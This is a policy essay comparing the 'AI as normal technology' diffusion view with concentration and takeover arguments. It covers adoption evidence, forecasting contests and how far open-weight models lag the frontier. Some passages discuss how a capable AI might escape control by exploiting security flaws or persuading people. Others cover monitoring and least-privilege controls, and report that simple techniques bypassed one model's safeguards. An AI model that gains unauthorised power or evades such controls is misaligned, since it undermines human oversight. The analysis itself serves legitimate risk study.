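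Fast progress at the first stage may do little to speed up the last. Air traffic control still depends on technology from the middle of the 20th century, despite the enormous cost of not modernizing it. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they are not predicting a halt in AI progress. Some readers had grown more favorable toward the original essay after GPT-5 disappointed them, but Narayanan and Kapoor replied that neither a weak model nor a breakthrough is evidence for or against their view. AI's rapid progress in 2026 therefore does not refute them, but benchmark scores cannot confirm their view either, and the relevant evidence is about how people use AI.

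The second stage can take a long time when developers have to learn from the real world. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, needed only a few hours of playing against itself to become better at chess than any human. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let the cars drive in harder conditions and collect better data. That took more than two decades because developers could safely expand testing only a little each round.

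The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, disputes this in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It argues that the delay reflects how inefficiently current AI learns from data, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and that future AI may learn much faster. This reply is good on learning but weaker on testing. Serious accidents are so rare that showing a car is safe takes a great many miles of driving, however quickly it learned.

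### Fifty kinds of prediction about people

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence for slow adoption comes from software that predicts what individuals will do or what will happen to them. In an earlier paper, they compiled about 50 uses of such software, including predictions of crime, child maltreatment and insurance risk. Organizations use most of these predictions to make decisions that seriously affect the people concerned.

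In most of the 50 cases, the software uses decades-old statistical techniques. The technique is usually regression, a formula that gives a fixed weight to each of a few hand-picked factors. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, are rare. Narayanan and Kapoor found no transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. They conclude that use lags decades behind invention in these fields.

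Narayanan and Kapoor think safety is a major reason the use of AI spreads slowly. An official can look at a regression and see why it gave someone a high score, but it is much harder to anticipate how a complicated model will behave in every situation. Their example is the medical software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration add further checks. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that adoption will remain slow wherever mistakes could have severe consequences.

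The sepsis tool is an awkward example because it shows that hospitals sometimes use a product before anyone has found its flaws. The continued use of regressions may also have another explanation. If a neural network predicted crime only slightly better than a simple formula, an agency would have little reason to switch even if both were safe. The finding clearly shows that old methods persist, but it is weaker evidence that safety concerns are the reason.

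The more important problem with using this evidence against the concentration argument is that nearly all of these models are narrow. Slow adoption of better sepsis predictors is weak evidence of what a frontier company will do with a general agent. The AI Futures Project goes further and calls the finding a relic of the 2010s, when linear predictors were among the few kinds of AI that seemed useful in courts and hospitals.

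### The fastest adopters

According to the AI Futures Project, Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious users of AI, but the most aggressive users will determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital needs meetings, contracts and training before it can install a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can simply open ChatGPT. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

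Narayanan and Kapoor reply that such figures do not distinguish access from use. In their guide, they cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks like transcribing dictated notes. About 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used one on a given day. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

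These figures are old, and some of the trends they describe did not last. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor noted that ChatGPT's growth slowed sharply after its first two months, taking about a year to go from 100 million to 200 million users, but by 2025 it had more than 800 million weekly users.

Evidence from medicine supports both sides. The FDA's list of AI devices still has none that use generative AI, so the official route is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expected. But doctors can use general models without going through the FDA.

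Hours of use are a poor measure of danger. The AI Futures Project mentions press reports, denied by the government, that AI may have suggested the formula behind President Trump's 2025 tariffs. A single conversation would have been enough to produce that formula. Average use determines how much AI changes the economy, but a catastrophe could come from one unusually reckless organization even if thousands of others were careful.

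An aggressive adopter of AI is a catastrophic risk only if it also has access to very capable AI or dangerous equipment. The AI Futures Project names AI companies, governments and militaries as groups that might have such access. A person who asks a chatbot for medical advice and never sees a doctor is also an aggressive adopter, but is unlikely to endanger anyone else.

AI companies fit this description best. They face little regulation, know how to use their own models, and can start using each one as soon as it is ready. The evidence on research acceleration is mixed, but it shows that they already rely on AI for much of their work.

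The evidence about the other two groups was weaker when the AI Futures Project wrote its reply. In a survey, 51% of government employees said they used AI daily or several times a week, but they might have used it to summarize documents. The US Defense Department had signed contracts worth $800 million with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. By Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, a contract shows that a military has bought access to AI, but not what it uses AI for.

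Criminals and terrorists may be the most aggressive adopters of AI. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers don't have to go through the slow process of organizational adoption. Their argument about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more and on how well society prepares, whereas their argument for slow change in the labor market depends on the speed of diffusion. Slow diffusion therefore doesn't protect against the kind of mass harm that premise 3 includes, such as a biological attack.

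### Whether internal use counts as deployment

Narayanan and Kapoor sum up their thesis in their guide by saying that AI's benefits and risks arise when it is deployed, not when it is developed. There are many steps between a new capability and its effects, and people can intervene at each one. Premise 4, that a system could cause a catastrophe without ever reaching the public, seems to contradict this.

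The claim is right if "deployment" means any use that lets a system affect the world, including internal deployment and tests from which agents can reach the internet. The Hugging Face incident showed that it is wrong if the word means only release to customers. The broader reading is more charitable and fits Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on what AI systems can reach.

But the second reading is also much less reassuring. When a hospital adopts an AI product, the developer, the hospital, its insurers and regulators can each slow things down. An AI company needs only its managers' agreement to give a new model to its own researchers. They need little training and can use a rough tool instead of a finished product. The company still goes through the four stages, but it can do so in days.

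Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside it, so the system can't remove them by improving its own design. A model that became ten times better at biology overnight would still need a laboratory, materials and time to run experiments. This is a strong reply to the claim that rapid self-improvement would automatically lead to catastrophe, but it is weaker for cyberattacks, where the main external limit is the security of other people's computers.

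The AI Futures Project expects a superintelligent system to overcome such limits too, for instance by influencing officials to cut red tape. This is unlikely to persuade Narayanan and Kapoor, who doubt AI will become that capable.

Slow diffusion therefore does little to weaken premise 4, but it is a reason to consider an internal system's access as well as its capability. A highly capable model that can only answer staff questions is less dangerous than a slightly weaker one that can run code, spend money and contact outsiders.

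### Power, intelligence and control

Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on deployment is based on a broader claim that debates about superintelligence focus on the wrong property. They think intelligence is poorly defined, especially in comparisons between species, and that nobody can measure it on a single scale. They think AI's impact depends on power, meaning the ability to modify one's environment. Technology and accumulated knowledge have given people far more power than their distant ancestors had, though human biology has changed little. They see AI as another tool that can add to human power, as long as people control it.

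The AI Futures Project answers the point about measurement with a joke from a 2017 paper, which used similar reasoning to "prove" that no machine could be larger than a human. Size also has several dimensions, and it is unclear whether a long, thin snake is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet is. Similarly, an AI could be far more intelligent than people even if nobody could say exactly how much more.

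This addresses the measurement problem but not the useful distinction between intelligence and power. AlphaGo, for example, was superhuman at Go but had almost no power. But a sufficiently intelligent system might be able to gain power that nobody gave it, by finding a security flaw or persuading someone to help. Its current access would then be a poor guide to how much damage it could do.

Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent this without making AI share human values. They recommend auditing systems before and during use, monitoring them so that people can step in, and giving each system only the access it needs, a cybersecurity principle called "least privilege". In their guide, they write that achieving this kind of control "doesn't even seem particularly hard".

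The AI Futures Project agrees that such methods are valuable while AI is close to human level, and includes some in its scenario. It compares them to good passwords, which protect people from ordinary criminals but not from the Mossad, Israel's intelligence service. Organizations facing opponents like that also have to make sure their staff are loyal, which is the equivalent of aligning the AI. How much control can achieve therefore depends on how capable AI becomes. It also depends on whether companies use the controls they have, which OpenAI failed to do before the Hugging Face incident.

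### The forecasting test

Narayanan and Kapoor make one prediction about capability that outsiders can check. They think there are few real-world cognitive tasks in which AI can outperform people by as much as it does in chess. In many others, chance limits how well anyone can do, and the best people are already close to that limit. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They expect this to hold particularly for teams of humans, and especially for teams with simple automated tools.

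The best evidence on forecasting comes from Metaculus, a platform where people and AI systems estimate the probability of future events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The scores below are averages per question. Zero would mean a tie, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

| Tournament | Bot team's score against professionals |
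|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer result was a statistical tie. If the teams had been equally good, chance would have produced a gap at least that large about 94% of the time. But four of the ten professionals each beat every bot. The choice of bots also mattered a lot, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

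AI did better in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. On August 20, a bot was in first place with two people behind it, according to the leaderboard in de Neufville (2026), *Tetlock Among the Machines*. When the contest ended in September, AI systems held the top two places, according to the news agency AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026), and an AI had won the Cup for the first time.

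Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, as they worded it, has held so far. They were thinking particularly of trained teams, while the Cup ranks individual contestants, and the best available comparison with a trained team was a tie. Metaculus questions also cover more than geopolitics. But a skeptic could correctly say in mid-2025 that AI was far behind professionals, and could no longer say so a year later. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote something similar in 2025 and has since changed his mind.

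The tie does not show whether Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation is correct. If the professionals were already close to the limit set by chance, the bots would catch up and then stop improving, which would look like the last two seasons. If there is no such limit near human level, the bots would still have to match the professionals before overtaking them. The improvement from spring to summer was too small to distinguish from noise, so it fits either explanation. A clear and lasting lead for the bots in 2027 would be strong evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's explanation.

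Such a lead may already exist outside tournaments. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Scott Alexander (2026) reports that a startup founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, believes him. Beating a market is impressive because its prices combine the judgments of many people with money at stake. But founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it, and a bot can make money by reacting faster than other traders, without better judgment.

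Narayanan and Kapoor could also reply that people can use AI. In their guide, they argue that human ability comes from mastering tools, including AI, so better AI can improve both sides of the comparison. This is true, but it makes the prediction harder to test. If the human team can consult the best AI forecaster, it should almost never do much worse than that forecaster. The original wording, "simple automated tools", is a fairer standard.

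Even a decisive win at forecasting would not by itself give an AI much power. Their prediction about persuasion matters more for a takeover, because an AI without a body would probably need people's help, and forecasting contests cannot test persuasion.

### Resilience or restriction

Because Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous capabilities to become widely available, they want governments to focus on resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan summed up preparation for catastrophic risks as "we have work to do but we're on track".

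The model for the diffusion reply is computer security. The internet let teenagers bring down major websites with malicious software. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and releasing fixes faster, while governments did not restrict access to computers. For years before language models, automated tools that anyone could download were far better than humans at finding flaws. These tools helped defenders at least as much as attackers, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing.

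For biology, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend screening DNA orders better, tracking dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI. For cyberattacks, they want the government to help schools, hospitals and power grids that cannot protect themselves. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI.

They contrast this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful AI in a few hands, as treaties do with nuclear weapons. Nuclear controls were partly enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. In their view, AI has no equally good physical bottleneck, and rivals can match frontier capabilities within months. A policy that relies on a single bottleneck could therefore fail all at once, for example if someone found a much cheaper way to train models.

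Several weak defenses can work better than one strong one, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose strict control of AI models would stop 90% of would-be attackers, while four weaker defenses would each independently stop half of those who reached them. The four together would let through about 6%, compared with 10% for the single control. If the single control failed, every attacker would get through, whereas about 13% would if one of the four failed. The advantage would shrink if the same AI could defeat several defenses at once, since they would no longer be independent.

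The second objection to restriction is political. *AI as Normal Technology* warns that nonproliferation concentrates power and creates single points of failure. If governments allowed only a few companies to hold frontier models, they would make premise 5 true by law. That would help keep the models from terrorists but increase the danger from the people who controlled them.

Kapoor and Narayanan also worry that governments would go too far. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Officials feared that criminals would use it to hide their communications, but encryption later became the basis of online banking and shopping. The episode is a good warning against overreaction, though encryption is mainly a defensive technology and could not have helped anyone build a biological weapon.

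Kapoor and Narayanan admit that resilience needs action from Congress, many agencies and local institutions, and that the US federal government is not known for doing this well. Resilience also works best against harms that people survive and learn from. Computer security improved after many damaging attacks, but a society that had permanently lost control to an AI system could not try again.

Restricting models and strengthening defenses can support each other. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing models before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that restrictions might help in the short run. They object to relying mainly on restriction. A delay of several months would help very little unless governments used it to repair hospital networks.

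Narayanan and Kapoor oppose building policy around loss of control partly because they consider catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could settle the matter. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled out an impact. They consider nuclear war different because no amount of observation will remove the uncertainty.

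The AI Futures Project replies that estimates of the risk of nuclear war are uncertain in much the same way. On Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or lower, and another quarter put it at 40% or higher. The project also points to early March 2020, when some commentators thought a COVID-19 pandemic was too speculative to act on because predicting one depended on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread.

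The response to the asteroid is a better guide to policy than either side's label. Although the 2% risk might have turned out to be zero, astronomers took it seriously and measured it more carefully. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's own view that reducing uncertainty should be a main goal of AI policy. But companies may build the AI systems in question before better measurements are available, so there is a case for taking some precautions now.

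### The November 2026 restatement

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the diffusion view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a new nonprofit research organization, STABL. They still expect the pace at which AI transforms society to depend more on human and organizational change than on progress in capabilities. They now call resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks and say it must become central, with alignment as one part of a broad set of defenses.

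Kapoor and colleagues distinguish their position from two others. Some people expect superintelligence to remove every obstacle, and others treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. In medicine, the first group expects AI to cure nearly all diseases quickly, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years but ask whether they could be made faster, for instance by testing drugs in computer simulations. Narayanan and Kapoor originally expected time to adapt partly because institutions are slow, so reforms that speed up the benefits of AI could also leave less time to notice harms.

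Narayanan and Kapoor's treatment of AI-driven AI research has changed the most. The 2025 essay discussed it briefly and predicted a gradual increase in automation. In the guide that September, they wrote that the field was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and that external bottlenecks would keep it from leading to superintelligence anyway. By November 2026, the first item on their research agenda was how to measure progress toward recursive self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues say they take the possibility seriously and want early warning of its effects.

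They have not adopted the AI Futures Project's forecasts. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones, and they think most tests of automated research measure only the first kind. In their own first tests, frontier agents tried to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the results. This is useful evidence that AI cannot yet replace a researcher, but weaker evidence about how much AI can speed up research, because an AI that cannot write a good paper alone can still make researchers much faster.

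Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests regularly with better models. If a model succeeds, that would count against the diffusion view, because Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in a footnote to their 2025 guide that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

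## How few the frontier systems are, and for how long

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against restricting AI partly on the grounds that rivals can match frontier capabilities within months. If they are right, this also weakens premise 5, which holds that few systems will be capable enough to cause a catastrophe when it matters.

### Companies at the public frontier

Three companies were at the frontier in the fall of 2026, judging by public test scores. In late October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 (Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a gap of 8 points has corresponded to about four months in 2026, so Google was roughly six weeks behind. The gaps change with every release, and by November 11 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had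 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in a later edition of the *Brief*).

The number of companies near the frontier depends on how far behind they are allowed to be. A limit of about six months adds Amazon and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Z.ai was about that far behind on cybersecurity. That makes three companies at the public frontier and at least six within roughly half a year of it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that on September 1 the top four models on another index had closed weights and the next four had open weights.

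### What outsiders know about unreleased models

Public scores can't show who has the best internal model. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI told Mills that unreleased models were far ahead of public ones, and Google may or may not be in a similar position.

Mathematics provides some public evidence of this lead. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to the Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026), the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mills reports that Alpöge used an unreleased research version of Claude. Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) notes that in September OpenAI had used an unreleased model to resolve that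 problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

Private models can also improve quickly. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that an unreleased research version of Claude tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in August, although it made progress on a related problem. Alpöge and Claude had a proof about three months later. The successful attempt may have used a better model, more computing, or both. Alpöge's work with AI produced more than 250,000 pages, so some of Anthropic's advantage may have been how much computing it could use on one problem.

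These proofs are good evidence that the lead exists but weak evidence of its size, because estimating it in months would require knowing when a public model could first have done the same. The lead might also be large in mathematics but small in biology or persuasion.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models matter more to premise 5 than additional closed ones do. Anyone with suitable hardware can run an open-weight model, and its developer cannot monitor the users or take the model back.

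Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each open-weight model's score on an index of general ability and looked up when a publicly available closed model first matched it. On December 3, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap seems to be larger in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports an October estimate by Epoch AI, in which the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, scored 160 on the cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 157 in March, and GPT-5.5 162 in April. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests.

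Timing explains part of the difference between three months and six to seven. The gap grows by a day each day until someone releases a better open-weight model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. GLM-5.3 was perhaps four or five months behind when it came out in August, and Epoch AI published its estimate about two months later, before Kimi K3.1 Pro was available. The cybersecurity gap may therefore have narrowed since.

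That still leaves a difference of two or three months at release, which may be because the tests measure different abilities. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also found a lag of several months in cybersecurity. Developers may put more effort into the general skills that popular benchmarks measure. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of 4–6 months on public ones but 8–10 months on those with private data. A short lag on a general index could therefore make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are.

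| Source and date | Ability | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Visual reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |

These estimates measure the gap from the date a closed model becomes available outside its company, which may be months after staff began using it, so they leave out the lead of unreleased models. Raschka acknowledges that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If the best internal model is three months ahead of the public frontier, an open-weight model three months behind that frontier is six months behind the internal model.

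### Concentration as a period

Claude Mythos Preview shows how an internal lead and an open-weight lag add up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says that staff began using an early version after a 24-hour review, held to make sure it would not damage the company's own systems. These were the main steps by which its hacking ability, or something close to it, reached other people:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
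|---|---|
| February 24 | Anthropic's staff get Mythos Preview |
| April 7 | Anthropic announces it and gives selected partners access |
| April | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reaches a slightly lower cybersecurity score |
| June 9 | The public gets Claude Fable 5, with safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity |
| August | Z.ai releases GLM-5.3, which anyone can download |

The process took about six months. GLM-5.3 scored slightly lower than Mythos Preview (160 against 165), but *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) concluded that it could also build complete cyberattacks without human help. In the paper's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but a US government testing center also found GLM-5.3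 to be the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity.

A future capability might spread on a similar schedule. Suppose a company starts using a model on January 1, 2027, that could guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen, and releases it with strong safeguards on April 1. If open-weight models catch up in three months, anyone could download the capability by July 1. If they take six or seven months, anyone could download it in October or November. The capability would be concentrated for six to ten months, and outsiders might not know it existed for the first three.

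Premise 5 is therefore true only for a limited time, and how much that matters depends on the kind of catastrophe. There will always be only a few systems at the frontier, but any given level of ability eventually falls behind it. A takeover requires a lead over everyone else, so few systems should be capable of one even as older models spread. Designing a pathogen requires a certain level of skill, which a model keeps when better models appear. Better defenses could raise the level an attacker needs, but the number of dangerous systems will still grow unless defenses improve as fast as open-weight models.

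Someone who downloads the weights of GLM-5.3 still can't run a million copies, so the concentration should last longest for harms that require running many copies. Smaller attacks are much cheaper. AISI estimated that one attempt at a simulated attack on a corporate network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, an earlier model, though on average the model stalled long before the end. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on consumer hardware matched the frontier within a year.

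### The unilateralist's curse

More holders also mean more chances for someone to make a bad decision. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call one version of this problem the "unilateralist's curse". It arises when several well-meaning people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each relies on their own judgment of whether it would do more good than harm. If the action is harmful, most of them may see that and hold back, but one person who is too optimistic can still go ahead. The larger the group, the more likely it is to include such a person.

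Suppose n companies each have a model whose weights would be too dangerous to publish. Each assesses the risk carefully, but has a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that publication is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one company publishes is 1 − 0.95^n. The same formula works for deliberate misuse, with a different rate. The last column assumes that one holder in 1,000 would use the model to cause mass harm. Both rates are invented.

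| Number of holders | At least one misjudges the risk | At least one misuses the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 23% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 64% | 2% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | Almost certain | 63% |

Even among five careful companies, there is almost a one-in-four chance of a serious mistake. Having few frontier developers is therefore much safer than having many, but it is still not safe, especially when they are deciding whether to train a system that might escape control. Misuse risk changes most when the weights become public, because the number of holders can then rise from a handful to thousands.

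Real decisions are not independent, because companies can read the same research and consult the same outside testers. This makes it less likely that only one of them gets the answer wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg also suggest that people in this position should be more reluctant to act than they would be on their own judgment alone. That advice could help prevent honest mistakes, but it would not deter a terrorist.

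Releasing weights fits the curse well because, as AISI points out, nobody can reverse a release. Anthropic and OpenAI require organizations to register before using the models that are best at hacking. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai spent two weeks on safety evaluation with vetted partners and then released the weights. Z.ai's decision alone made the other developers' restrictions much less effective. The curse applies only if the release did more harm than good, so this doesn't prove that Z.ai misjudged the risk.

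### Defenders and rivals

Releasing a capable model also has benefits. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3 can help defenders as well as attackers. AISI notes that organizations can run open-weight models privately and use them for some kinds of safety research. Hugging Face's defenders relied on an open-weight model during the July attack.

Defenders can also benefit from a capability before it spreads. Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. This is good evidence for giving defenders a head start, but a small group of partners cannot secure every hospital and small business. Organizations without early access may have to wait for a wider release, which would also give attackers the capability.

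Attackers and defenders with the same model may be unevenly matched. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, studied the "patch gap", the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. GLM-5.3 analyzed fixes that Mozilla had published for the Firefox browser but not yet sent to users, identified the flaws they repaired, and built attacks that could read files and steal saved passwords when someone simply opened a web page. The attacks worked against six recent versions of Firefox and cost about $1,000 each. Publishing fixes before users receive them therefore helps attackers, a danger Mozilla could reduce by delivering fixes faster.

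Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reconsidered the risks after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October. Lambert saw the strain on security teams as a sign that the system was working, with more people and money going into repairs. But the number of vulnerabilities was still rising exponentially. Disclosures are ambiguous evidence, because they increase when defenders find more flaws to fix or when attackers find more to exploit.

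Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that it is already too late to keep powerful hacking tools away from malicious users. Even if that is true of cybersecurity, governments could still try to limit the spread of biological capabilities that do not yet exist.

The strongest reason to want capabilities to spread is that close rivals leave a company or government less time to use its lead to seize power. But if capabilities spread quickly, terrorists also get an earlier chance to download a dangerous model. One compromise would be for several independent organizations to hold frontier models without releasing the weights, though the table above suggests that even with so few holders, one might make a serious mistake.

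### What could lengthen or shorten the lag

Computing power is one of the main barriers to catching up. Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that when Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July, demand exceeded the company's computing capacity, and it stopped accepting new subscribers within three days. But a shortage of chips can encourage companies to publish weights, because other companies can then run the model on their own hardware. Scarce computing power may therefore delay the development of a capability but speed up its spread afterward.

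Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, could shorten the lag. The White House said in an April 2026 memorandum that models made through unauthorized distillation could look comparable on certain benchmarks without matching the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer consistently true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as an example.

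Companies can make distillation harder by keeping a model private or blocking its most dangerous answers. Anthropic did both with Mythos Preview, yet within about five months of the model's announcement, GLM-5.3 came close to its hacking ability. Secrecy about research methods might slow rivals more, since it also affects those who make their own discoveries. Anyone who stole the weights of the best internal model could catch up immediately. That would add only one holder unless the thieves published the weights, in which case anyone could run the model.

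If the leading companies kept their best models internal, as some of their employees have discussed, the lag that Raschka measures would probably shrink, because open-weight developers would be catching up with public models that were no longer improving. Their lag behind the best internal models might be growing at the same time.
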